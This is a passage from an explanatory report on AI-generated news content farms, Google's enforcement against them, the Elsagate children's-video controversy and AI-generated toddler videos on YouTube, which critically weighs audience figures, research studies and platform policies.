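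Manach's French list is much longer, with more than 15,000 sites in July 2026. Next, the technology news site that publishes his work, had counted about 20,000 by November. The French total can exceed NewsGuard's total for 16 languages because Next counts sites whose articles appear to be mostly AI-generated, without applying NewsGuard's other tests. Neither count is complete, and both make the industry look more crowded than it is, since Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites.

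### Major brands and false stories

NewsGuard found that 141 major brands had advertised on AI content farms within two months. This shows how easily the ads end up there, but not how much the brands spent. PPC Land cites an estimate by the Association of National Advertisers that about 15% of ad spending reaches made-for-advertising sites. The estimate predates the recent growth in AI-written sites and doesn't separate them from sites with human writers.

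In October 2025, an AI content farm called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at halftime. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Ads for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and other companies appeared with the story, so these companies unknowingly helped pay for it.

Another site, CitizenWatchReport, falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it. NewsGuard does not say how many people believed either story or whether the senators suffered any lasting damage.

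It is also unclear whether a language model made these stories up. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* attributes fabricated claims to the lack of editorial oversight, which is plausible because language models invent facts. But a person could have invented the Bad Bunny story just as easily, and an operator paid per visit has little reason to remove it in either case.

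The harm to particular people is easier to identify at Brown Brothers Media. Former insiders told Dupré and Christian that the company fired a large share of its writers as it adopted generative AI. The journalists also found plagiarism and invented authors with fraudulent credentials on its sites. Readers who trusted *Space Daily* for its earlier reporting had no obvious sign that its owner now produced articles differently.

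### How many people read them

NewsGuard's count gives a site with no visitors the same weight as a popular one, so audience figures are better evidence of influence. The most useful figures come from France, where the audience measurement company Médiamétrie records the browsing of a panel of 20,000 people and uses it to estimate visits by the whole population.

In October 2025, 15.7 million people, or 24.5% of the French population, visited at least one of the AI-generated sites on Next's list (Next, 2025). Médiamétrie could measure 231 of those sites, but its panel had visited only 186 of them since January. The other 45, about a fifth, had audiences too small for the panel to detect.

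*Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, 2026) estimates that the share of the French population visiting AI-generated news sites had risen to nearly 40% by July 2026. The estimate covers 232 sites that had appeared among the 1,000 most visible in Google Discover or that Microsoft's MSN portal had recommended. People over 50 were the most exposed, according to *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information* (Journal du Net, 2026).

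These figures show that the sites reach a mass audience, but not that 40% of French people rely on them for news, since anyone who taps on a headline and leaves after five seconds counts as a visitor. In 2025 the sites had nearly 2 million visitors on a typical day, so the average visitor came on about four days a month. The list of sites also changed between the two editions, which could account for part of the rise.

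### Google's rules and how it enforces them

Google allows AI-written articles but prohibits "scaled content abuse", its term for producing large numbers of pages mainly to gain visibility in search rather than to help readers. It updated its spam filters in August 2026, and *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that the update mostly caught mass-generated AI pages. In October, Google began telling sites to fact-check AI content by hand before publishing it, including titles and image descriptions (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*). AutoBait's sites each published dozens of articles a day, too many for its operators to realistically check by hand.

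On the night of November 3, Google removed nine large French AI-generated news sites from Discover. Le Fil IA, which discloses that its own news is AI-written, summarizes Next's reporting in *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). In an email to one publisher, Google cited scaled content abuse and cloaking, which means showing search engines different content from what readers see. The publishers have to overhaul their content before they can request a review.

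The nine sites had recognizable names. Three belonged to the magazine publisher Reworld Media. Five came from SICESI, a contractor that ran sections of the websites of the newspapers *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*. A reader who saw an article from one of those sections in Discover would have had good reason to think that the newspaper's journalists had written it.

These nine sites, out of the 20,000 on Next's list, had supplied about 2% of all the articles that Discover showed in France. Google can evidently reduce the audience for AI-written news a good deal by acting against a few popular sites. But it acted late, since eight of the nine had regularly appeared in a public top ten of AI-generated sites in Discover. An operator with dozens of other sites can also try to make up the lost traffic elsewhere.

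Google was slow to act against Brown Brothers Media too. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) found that the company's traffic seemed to come mostly from Google, and that its articles often filled the top of Google News' personalised "For You" page. Many had very long, emotionally manipulative headlines on slight variations of one story. When the journalists asked Google about this, it gave a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. That appeared to change after they published their investigation, and by September 30 Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

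*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that before the US midterm elections, Google's products avoided promoting a group of fake local news sites that ChatGPT used in its answers. Those sites had a political purpose, so the case doesn't show how well Google filters sites funded by advertising. Google also has a financial conflict of interest in filtering ad-funded sites. The Decoder says that it probably profits from many AI content farms through AdSense, its service for placing ads on other people's websites.

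At an event in Zurich on December 4, 2026, Google said that Discover now used search engine signals that target AI slop. A year earlier, it had described Discover as having only "minimal alignment" with search rankings (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*). Discover also has an eligibility check that filters out policy violations and low-quality material, according to *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026). If the filters work, the French sites should lose much of the audience that Médiamétrie measured in July.

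## Children's videos tuned to the algorithm before generative AI

Years before AI could generate a cartoon from a prompt, producers of children's videos used costumes and cheap animation to compete for YouTube's recommendations. Their most notorious videos led to Elsagate, a controversy named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. From about 2014, channels published videos that looked suitable for small children but put familiar characters in violent, sexual or frightening situations. Some of the videos appeared in the YouTube Kids app. The controversy had reached the national press by late 2017.

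### Characters, keywords and variants

The producers used characters that children already knew, usually without permission. In some videos, adults dressed as Spider-Man and Elsa acted out sketches without dialogue, so children in any country could follow them. Other videos were imitation cartoons. In an episode of the British series *Peppa Pig*, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa. In one imitation, the dentist tortures her before she turns into several Iron Man robots and dances. James Bridle's *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), an essay by a British writer and artist, reports that this version appeared on the first page of results for "peppa pig dentist".

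Producers filled video titles with popular search terms. Bridle found a video called "BURIED ALIVE Outdoor Playground Finger Family Song Nursery Rhymes Animation Education Learning Video". A title like this could match many searches and help the video appear beside other children's videos or play after them.

They also made many versions of whatever was popular. The Finger Family is a nursery rhyme that works with almost any set of characters. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions on YouTube but did not explain the count. Some channels assembled their versions from stock animations and audio tracks. With ten sets of characters, ten songs and ten backgrounds, a producer could make 1,000 different videos without drawing anything new.

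Respectable channels also tuned their videos to the algorithm. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group of children's entertainers, published about one professionally made video a week. Its performers sang the Finger Family song as farm animals, safari animals and Batman characters, and the videos' titles read like lists of keywords.

### Why very young viewers were profitable

A friend who worked in digital video told Bridle that a studio of perhaps half a dozen people could make such cartoons. It could reuse character models and recorded movements, and small children would not mind crude animation. The studio earned money from the ads YouTube placed on the videos, so getting a large number of views mattered more than the quality of any one video.

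When a video ended, YouTube's autoplay started another. A toddler who can't read titles may watch whatever comes next or tap a picture at the side of the screen. Producers also joined songs into compilations of an hour or more. All of this added watch time, which counted in YouTube's recommendations. The company's satisfaction surveys were of little use for these videos because toddlers can't fill them in.

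Nobody outside YouTube knows how much of the viewing was real. Bridle believed that bots had made, watched and commented on a huge number of the videos, but presented no data on this.

### Bridle's argument that nobody designed the result

Bridle compared the strangest videos to T-shirts with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Knife Her". The sellers had fed an unchecked list of verbs into a program that made the images automatically, and neither they nor the distributor noticed the slogans it produced.

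Like Shrimp Jesus, children's videos could become strange without anyone planning the result, but over several steps. In one example from the essay, the heads of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* float onto the wrong bodies while a girl from another film cries at each mismatch. Bridle supposes that a harmless video of swapped heads once made children laugh and rose in the rankings, and that other producers then added "wrong heads" to their keywords and combined the idea with the Finger Family song and the crying from a trend called "Bad Baby".

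Bridle concluded that "the system is complicit in the abuse", meaning YouTube's recommendations and advertising as well as the people uploading videos. In a letter to creators that December, YouTube (2017) instead blamed "bad actors" for spamming the platform with videos falsely presented as family-friendly. Each explanation is probably right for some videos. A troll may have drawn Peppa drinking bleach, but trolling does not explain why thousands of channels published near-identical songs about colours.

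The evidence of automation in Bridle's essay is weak because it comes mostly from the titles and look of the videos. Journalists who traced some of the channels found people making the videos. A man connected to a channel of counterfeit cartoons in Ho Chi Minh City said a team of about 100 was making them. One of the creators of Webs and Tiaras, a popular channel of costumed sketches, described it as a project among friends in Canada. Bridle's claim that responsibility is "impossible to assign" therefore goes too far. A studio that animates a torture scene for toddlers is responsible for it, even if it copied the idea from a successful video.

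### A classifier for disturbing videos

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, tried to measure how common the videos were. They found videos using search terms and channels from a Reddit forum about Elsagate, and search terms from a forum that lists ordinary cartoons. For comparison, they added random videos and the most popular ones in five countries, for a total of 12,097 starting videos. They then followed the top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps, which added about 844,000 more.

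Two of the researchers and one of 76 students reviewed each video in a sample of about 5,000. They settled disagreements by majority and dropped the 4% of videos on which all three disagreed. That left 4,797:

| Label | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Appropriate for children aged 1 to 5 and likely to interest them | 1,513 |
| Disturbing | Aimed at those children, but with frightening, violent, sexual or similar content | 929 |
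| Restricted | Aimed at older viewers and unsuitable for anyone under 17 | 419 |
| Irrelevant | Harmless, but not of interest to toddlers | 1,936 |

Judging what disturbs a toddler is partly subjective, and the reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts videos into categories, on these labels. It used each video's title, tags, thumbnail, viewing statistics and a few other details such as length, but not the footage. It assigned the correct label, out of four, only 64% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into "appropriate" (suitable or irrelevant) and "inappropriate" (disturbing or restricted), accuracy rose to 84.3%. But labelling every video appropriate would have been 71.9% accurate, because that share of the labelled videos was appropriate.

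Across all the videos collected, the classifier flagged 1.05% of the Elsagate-related ones and 0.45% of those from ordinary cartoon searches. The Elsagate-related group included many harmless videos because most of the group was recommended videos.

Among the Elsagate-related videos in the labelled sample, suitable ones had substantially more views than disturbing ones. This makes it doubtful that YouTube's metrics specifically rewarded frightening children. A producer could still profit from a disturbing video if it was cheap to make and got some of the traffic meant for Peppa Pig.

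### The simulated toddler

Papadamou and colleagues estimated how often a child would come across such a video by writing a program that browsed YouTube at random. It searched for a term, opened one of the top ten results, then opened one of that video's recommendations, and continued for ten steps. It repeated this 100 times for each search term, and the classifier judged every video along the way.

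At least one inappropriate video appeared in 3.5% of the sessions that used terms from the Elsagate forum, with inappropriate words removed, and in 1.3% of those that used ordinary children's terms. The paper's abstract says that young children are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos, which is wrong for a single session but more reasonable for regular viewing. If a child had one such session a day and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one encounter in 30 days would be 32% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one.

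The real rates may have been higher. The researchers checked all 338 videos the classifier flagged during the sessions and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it passed as appropriate and found that 1.6% were disturbing. If that sample was typical, the classifier missed around 2,800 disturbing videos, about ten for every one it caught. But 1.6% of 300 is only about five videos, so this estimate is very rough.

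Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the start of a session, and fewer appeared with each further step, so the simulation does not support the idea that recommendations led children to ever worse material. Search results seem to have been at least as much of a problem. However, the program chose videos at random and had no viewing history, while YouTube could learn what a real child kept watching. The researchers also could not test YouTube Kids, which offered no way to collect its videos automatically.

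Papadamou's later doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), includes the toddler study and applies similar methods to misogynistic and pseudoscientific videos. For pseudoscience, Papadamou added viewing history to the analysis by creating user profiles with different histories and comparing what YouTube showed them. Pseudoscientific videos were more common in search results than on the homepage or among the recommendations beside a video. This fits the pattern in the toddler study, but the thesis did not repeat the experiment with children's profiles.

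### Studios that tested children's attention

Professional studios also adjusted their videos to hold children's attention. The largest example is *CoComelon*, a series of animated songs about a toddler called JJ. Jay Jeon, a Californian father, began uploading the videos to YouTube in 2006, and Moonbug Entertainment bought his studio in 2020. TIME's *Inside the Making of CoComelon, the Children's Entertainment Juggernaut* describes how Moonbug released a new episode every Monday, often with a new character or kind of story. Within days, analysts in London used YouTube's data to work out what had held viewers' attention, and the writers put more of it in later episodes. Tubular Labs' *How Moonbug Uses Data and Insights to Launch New Kids' Shows* gives yellow buses and diggers as examples of what did well.

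Moonbug also watched children directly. MDLinx's *This top 10 kid's show actually hurts development*, citing the *New York Times*, describes a device called the Distractatron, a small screen beside the main one that played dull everyday scenes, each about 20 seconds long. Researchers noted whether a child looked away from the show to the small screen, which presumably meant the child had lost interest in the show.

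The idea of tuning children's videos to hold attention came from public-service television. Bridle (2021), in *The Great Distractor*, explains that the makers of *Sesame Street* set up a slide projector next to the television and showed a new picture every seven and a half seconds. Observers recorded which parts of an episode children watched despite the slides, and the producers fixed or dropped segments that didn't hold their attention. But *Sesame Street* also had a curriculum and paid for research into what children learned. Its producers used attention to teach, whereas Bridle argues that YouTube pursued it only for profit.

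That criticism is partly unfair to Moonbug, which told TIME that educational consultants reviewed its scripts. The writers cut a line from one episode that called pacifiers babyish, because many viewers were babies. Dimitri Christakis, a child-health researcher in Seattle, doubted that *CoComelon* was educational. He thought its on-screen words made it look educational to parents, but children still learning to talk could not use them.

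Testing cannot explain all of the show's popularity. The show already had 2 billion views a month in December 2018, before Moonbug owned it, and the pandemic later increased demand for children's programmes. Small children also like repetition. Nielsen found that the average viewer aged two to five watched each of the show's 15 streaming episodes nearly three times in one quarter (Gahan, 2022).

The New Yorker's *Screen Grab* (2024) reports that shots in *CoComelon* typically change every one to three seconds, and child-development experts have criticised the pace. But the American Academy of Pediatrics said in 2025 that no research had tested whether the show helps or hurts toddlers' development. The fact that it holds their attention does not prove that it harms them. Evidence that Elsagate videos harmed children is also limited. Parents reported that frightened children could not sleep,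 but neither Bridle nor Papadamou and colleagues studied the children.

### What YouTube changed

YouTube's first step, announced in June 2017, was to remove ads from videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, even as a joke. Wright, a YouTube vice president, wrote in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had done so for about 3.5 million videos by late November. Such videos could stay online, but YouTube began restricting those with mature themes to logged-in adults.

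YouTube was stricter about videos that might endanger real children. In one week that November, it closed more than 50 channels and deleted thousands of videos. It also closed Toy Freaks, a channel with over 8 million subscribers on which a father filmed his two daughters, often while they were scared or crying.

In January 2018 YouTube made it harder for small channels to earn advertising money. The Drum's *YouTube doubles down on brand safety* (2018) reports that most of the affected channels had been making less than $100 a year. The change made it less profitable to spread thousands of nearly identical videos across tiny channels, but large channels could carry on as before.

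Papadamou and colleagues' data suggest that many disturbing videos survived YouTube's purge. By May 2019, only 20.5% of the disturbing videos in their labelled sample had gone offline, and YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the rest. The disturbing videos were 942 days old on average by then, so YouTube had had plenty of time to find them. These figures exclude videos that YouTube deleted before the researchers began collecting, and they can't show how much worse the problem would have been without the purge.

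The largest penalty came from a privacy case, in which Google and YouTube agreed in September 2019 to pay $170 million to settle allegations that they had illegally collected children's personal information without their parents' consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received $136 million and New York State received the rest, according to the FTC's *Google and YouTube Will Pay Record $170 Million* (2019). Two of the agency's commissioners dissented. One, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted a technical safeguard to ensure that targeted advertising to children stopped, according to EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019).

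From January 2020, YouTube required creators to say which videos they had made for children and stopped showing personalised ads on those videos, so each view earned less. This hurt all producers, but careful ones had higher costs to recover than those who made videos cheaply. Bridle wrote in 2021 that the new limits had driven away many legitimate producers without adequately protecting children, but gave no figures for either claim.

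Some producers moved on to other characters. In March 2021, *Wired* found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. The magazine did not consider this a repeat of Elsagate, because the videos were not on YouTube Kids and much of the shocking material appeared only in the thumbnails.

Elsagate shows that people didn't need generative AI to distort children's videos in pursuit of metrics. Popular characters, reusable animation and a platform that paid for views were enough. A researcher whose lab rates the YouTube videos that toddlers watch told Brookings (2026) that rather vacuous computer-generated cartoons had always existed, but that AI-generated material aimed at children had appeared only in the last year or two. Before then, producers had to pay people to make the videos. Even with Moonbug's resources, an episode of *CoComelon* took 12 to 14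 weeks.

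## AI-generated videos for toddlers on YouTube

Generative AI removed most of the cost of making a children's cartoon. In early 2025 a popular content creator told her YouTube audience that AI-generated animation for young children was a "huge opportunity" and that a beginner could make it in minutes from a simple prompt. Her tutorial has more than 335,000 views. Sullivan (2026), in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*, an article for the education news site The 74, reports that some makers of these videos live overseas, but many are Americans with a phone or a computer.

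### How the videos are made

张 (2026), in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the usual steps:

1. A language model writes the script.
2. An image or video generator makes the pictures.
3. A speech synthesizer supplies the voices, and a music generator supplies the tune.
4. A publishing program uploads the finished video.

The channel's creator never has to draw, sing or appear on camera. Carla Engelbrecht, who has made digital products for Sesame Street and PBS Kids, told Sullivan that creators often use AI to choose the themes too.

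A channel called Jo Jo Funland started in August 2025 and posted more than 10,000 videos in its first seven months, or about 50 a day. Sesame Street, which also makes television episodes, has put about 3,900 videos on YouTube in 20 years, or roughly one every two days. The Spanish newspaper *El País* found another channel, which shows traffic-safety cartoons, that had uploaded over 4,000 videos since April 2025. In one of them, two children cross a road and one turns into a balloon and floats away.

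The mistakes in the videos are better evidence that nobody checks them than the rate of 50 uploads a day, because one person could watch 50 short songs in an afternoon.

张 reports that some accounts try out different covers and characters and keep the ones that get the most views. In this ordinary feedback loop, a person or a simple rule makes the selection. None of the reporting describes a children's channel whose software rewrites its own prompts based on view counts.

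### The New York Times investigation

In February 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation of what YouTube recommends to small children, which Malaysia's *The Star* reprinted as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Over several weeks, reporters watched videos from popular channels such as *CoComelon*, *Bluey* and *Ms Rachel*, then scrolled through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 recommended videos.

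To identify AI-generated videos, the reporters looked for YouTube's AI label and for visual errors. They also used an AI detector, because some videos were too polished to identify by eye. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with arms as well as legs comes out of an egg. An alphabet video shows an elephant and a flamingo doing gymnastics on tightropes. Many of the channels called themselves educational.

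In one 15-minute session of Shorts after *CoComelon*'s "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The figure includes every video with such visuals, regardless of quality. The article gives no percentage for the other sessions. If each Short lasted 20 seconds, the session covered about 45 videos, and a sample that small could easily give 30% or 50% on another day. The children's advocacy group Fairplay later cited the figure as though it applied to recommendations after popular preschool shows in general.

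The *Times* sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube suspended all five from its payment programme and blocked them from the YouTube Kids app. It also removed three realistic-looking AI videos that the reporters had found there.

One mother in the article, Allison Sims, used to put on *Ms Rachel* or *The Wiggles* for her two-year-old while she made dinner. The girl soon learned to scroll through Shorts by herself. Sims found several disturbing ones in the watch history and took the app off the iPad.

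### Dangerous and mistaken lessons

Jo Jo Funland's "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song" is supposed to teach children about riding in a car. Two cartoon children sit in the front of a moving car without seatbelts. Later the girl floats alongside a car while the boy rides in what looks like the hood, and then both walk down the middle of a road with traffic behind them. They sing that "green means right". The video got almost 50,000 views in five months.

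Engelbrecht has collected other examples. In one, a baby swallows whole grapes, which can choke an infant. A baby also eats honey, which can cause infant botulism, a potentially fatal illness. A teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic until cooked. Sullivan does not report that any child was hurt after copying a video.

Other videos merely contain errors. A song about the 50 US states shows names such as "Conmecticut" and "Oklolodia", and a lesson on vowels shows consonants. Sometimes the mistakes start halfway through, so a parent who previews the first few seconds will miss them. YouTube took action against at least seven channels after Sullivan contacted the company. According to an update to the article, it terminated seven.

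### Why watch time says little about toddlers

Toddlers can't judge whether a lesson is correct and seldom decide to stop watching, whereas an adult who finds a video pointless can close it, dislike it or complain.

Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who studies children's media, said at a Brookings panel in July 2026 that young children have weak control over their attention and look at whatever is new or flashy. This normally helps them learn about unfamiliar objects. A video can exploit the same reflex with sparkles, explosions and "surprise eggs" that open to reveal something unexpected. The child keeps looking but may not be following what happens.

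When a parent plays YouTube videos for a toddler while cooking dinner, the watch time mostly reflects how long the parent is busy. If cooking takes 20 minutes, YouTube records about 20 minutes of watch time whether the child watches a well-made story about brushing teeth or a video of animals hatching from the wrong eggs.

Parents could judge videos for their toddlers, but they often put one on because they can't watch with the child. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube was testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. Surveys don't solve the problem either, because parents would have to answer on their toddlers' behalf, and a parent who was in another room may not know what was on.

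Public broadcasters have tested whether children learn from programmes as well as whether they watch them. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings panel that PBS Kids producers showed unfinished programmes to children and changed the programmes if the children got confused, lost interest or didn't learn what the producers intended. Engagement was a necessary part of the test because children can't learn from a programme they don't watch. Such testing takes months, so a channel that uploads 50 videos a day can't do it for each one.

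### Evidence of harm

The most useful experiment would show some toddlers AI-made videos and others comparable videos made by people, then test both groups. Fairplay, the *Times* and the Brookings panel cite no such study. Most of the relevant evidence comes from older television experiments, screen-time studies and expert judgment.

Very young children learn less from videos than the makers often promise. *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (DeLoache et al., 2010) found that children aged 12 to 18 months who watched a popular vocabulary DVD several times a week for four weeks learned no more of its words than children who never saw it. The children who learned most had no DVD, but their parents tried to teach them the words during everyday activities. A misspelled alphabet song may do little harm at that age because children learn little from it. Mistakes probably matter more for preschoolers,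 who can learn from well-designed programmes.

Copying an action is easier than learning a word. *Imitation of Televised Models by Infants* (Meltzoff, 1988) found that many children of 14 and 24 months copied what they saw an adult do with an unfamiliar toy on television, even a day later. The videos of babies eating grapes and honey are therefore more worrying than the ones that misspell the names of states, although the study tested whether children imitate a real adult's simple movements, not a cartoon's.

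In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television on Young Children's Executive Function* (2011), Lillard and Peterson randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to spend nine minutes watching a fast, fantastical cartoon, watching a slower educational cartoon, or drawing. The children who watched the fast cartoon then did worse than the others on tests of self-control and working memory. In 2015, Lillard and other colleagues tested the effects of speed and fantasy separately in an experiment with 80 children. Fantastical shows lowered scores whether they were fast or slow, and realistic shows did not.

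This is the best experimental reason to worry about videos of impossible events, such as horses hatching from eggs. But the researchers tested children immediately after viewing, so the effect may have worn off within the hour, and they used cartoons made by people. If impossible events are the cause, plenty of ordinary children's television has the same problem.

Impossible events can even help infants learn. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds small tricks, such as a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall. The babies then learned new facts about that ball more readily and tested it by banging it on a surface. A child watching a stream of Shorts can't pick up and test what they see, and the next impossible event appears within seconds.

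**Confusion about what is real.** The developmental psychologist McCall Booth told the *Times* that children who get used to improbable but realistic-looking events may later find it harder to recognize fakes. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics, goes further, warning of "brain stunt" because a toddler's brain is still forming. Both predictions are based on what researchers know about development. Fairplay makes a similar argument, citing studies in which adults failed to identify AI-generated material, but those studies can't show how a child's understanding develops over several years.

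Fairplay's *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026) cites studies that link more screen time with tantrums, unusual sensory processing and less physical activity. These studies concern screens in general, and the behaviour may partly cause the screen time, since parents may give a tablet to a child who is already having tantrums. Family circumstances may also explain some of the link. Radesky's group found that children without access to good childcare were more likely to watch YouTube regularly, and lack of childcare could affect behaviour regardless of screen time.

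The *Times* notes that few studies have examined short videos and young children. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) pooled 71 studies, mostly of teenagers and adults, and found that heavier users of short video did worse on measures of attention and self-control. This does not establish that short videos cause these problems, even in adults, because people with poor attention may be more drawn to them.

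Pointless videos take up time that toddlers could spend playing, sleeping or talking with people. This applies just as well to dull cartoons made by people. Fairplay cites a 2020 Common Sense Media report, published before AI video generators became common, which found that only about 5% of YouTube videos labelled educational were of high educational quality. A child who watches AI slop today might therefore otherwise have watched something nearly as empty. Radesky worries that the quantity of slop will crowd the remaining good videos out of the feed, but nobody has measured this.

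The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated content for young children. This is a sensible precaution, because a toddler loses nothing by missing these videos.

### How an essay about TikTok became news of cognitive decline

*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes AI-generated TikTok videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables mutilate each other. In one video, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that "the Carrot State will rise again", a play on an Islamic State slogan. Three researchers at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism, wrote the essay, which the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) published on August 10, 2026.

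The researchers found the clips by monitoring TikTok. They do not say how many clips they examined or how many children saw them, and they did not study any viewers. They warn that such videos "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate". They use "brain rot" loosely to mean the psychological and cultural effects of constantly consuming fast, fragmented media, and their essay does not contain the phrase "cognitive decline".

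A week later, the finding appeared in the headline of Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies in kids* (2026), which attributed it to a "new study". The article's web address uses "causes" instead of "could cause". The headline of the German version, Euronews' *Studie* (2026), also leaves out the uncertainty, stating that AI slop weakens children's mental development and promotes violent tendencies.

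The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* pointed out that the essay involved no experiment, cognitive tests or sample of children, and that long-term controlled research is still missing. It was wrong to say that the researchers write in the conditional throughout, because they state as fact that the videos normalise extremist and violent narratives, which their monitoring could not establish. The essay already claimed more than its evidence supported, and the journalists exaggerated it further.

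The essay is useful evidence that violent clips with a childish look exist on TikTok and can get past its moderation. It contains very little about toddlers on YouTube, which is not clear from its headline.

### Fairplay's demands

On April 1, 2026, Fairplay sent its letter to the heads of Google and YouTube. Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026) counts 135 organisations and 102 experts among the signatories, including the American Federation of Teachers, Radesky, Suskind and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They asked the companies to:

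- label all AI-generated content on YouTube clearly
- ban it from YouTube Kids
- ban AI-generated "Made for Kids" videos from the main site
- stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18
- give parents a switch to turn it off, even in search results
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children

The last demand targeted Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make animation for children. Google's AI Futures Fund had invested $1 million in the studio, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

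The letter is inconsistent about the evidence. It says that "there is much we don't know" about how AI content affects children, but also that the videos are already having "profound impacts". Fairplay argues more convincingly that companies should have to show the videos are safe before putting them in front of toddlers, which they didn't do. That justifies caution even without proof of harm, but it is a weaker reason to ban every AI-made children's video, including ones that educators have checked.

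### YouTube's reply and the rules for YouTube Kids

YouTube spokesperson Boot Bullwinkle said the company limits AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels" and lets parents block channels. He added that 15 channels the *Times* mentioned were not on YouTube Kids. In *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, Gioino (2026) reports that YouTube was also developing AI labels for the app but gave no date.

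The limit evidently failed to keep out some AI videos, since the *Times* found three realistic ones in the app. How often this happens is unknown. Sullivan found none of the videos from her article in the app. The app is supposed to be a filtered version of YouTube with far fewer channels. But many families use the main site instead, so even a perfect filter in the app would leave much of the audience unprotected.

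YouTube's other rules for children's videos don't mention AI but could cover much of this material. Its *Guide to Quality Principles* classifies videos as low quality if they are "deceptively educational", hinder comprehension or encourage negative behaviours. A road-safety song that shows children walking in traffic seems to do all three. *Best practices for kids & family content* applies the same principles to Shorts. Engadget's *YouTube will begin demonetizing 'low-quality' kids videos next month* reported that, from late 2021, channels aimed at children would risk losing advertising revenue for low-quality videos.

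YouTube's enforcement is weak. It acted against particular channels after journalists sent it examples. Rachel Franz, who directs Fairplay's programme for young children, called this a "Band-Aid approach" and pointed out that YouTube had removed 150,000 videos during Elsagate in 2017. A company that could remove that many videos should be able to find a channel with 10,000 uploads without a reporter's help.

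### AI as a production tool

Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, works full time on her channel, Suno Kids TV, making AI videos of animals and sing-along songs. When the *Times* asked whether the visual effects might distract children, she replied that television and other YouTube channels also rely heavily on them. She has a point, since professional studios tune their shows to hold attention. But the better studios also pay for a curriculum and testing, which copying their effects doesn't provide.

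Lowenstein sees more promising uses for AI, which could help producers make versions of a programme in dozens of languages, adapt stories to a child's reading level or try out ideas quickly, leaving more time to improve the lesson. For him, the important difference is whether someone designed a video around a child's development. Radesky is more sceptical of videos that a model assembles alone, because she thinks good stories depend on a person who wants to pass something on to a child.

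Engelbrecht, who uses AI in her own work, supports labels but worries they would penalize careful creators along with careless ones. Fairplay's proposed ban on "Made for Kids" AI videos would affect creators like her even more. A rule based on whether a teacher reviewed the video would fit the problem better, but YouTube can't tell that from the finished video.

### Why many cartoons have no visible label

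YouTube's disclosure rules are meant to stop people from mistaking fake footage for real events. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic AI scenes but exempts unrealistic ones, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. Most AI videos for toddlers are cartoons, so their visuals are exempt. But "Vroom Vroom!" is dangerous for toddlers because of the behaviour it shows, and the cartoon style doesn't make that behaviour any safer.

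The exemption may not cover some nursery rhymes, because creators must disclose AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video. A cartoon built around an AI-generated song would seem to need disclosure, even though its pictures don't.

Parents might still not see the label. In May 2026 YouTube moved the label for photorealistic AI content directly below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that labels for animated or unrealistic content stay in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. YouTube also began adding labels automatically when it detected significant photorealistic AI use that a creator had not disclosed. Mashable's *YouTube hardens AI policy but it includes a big exception* (2026) reports that the new labels do not appear on YouTube Kids.

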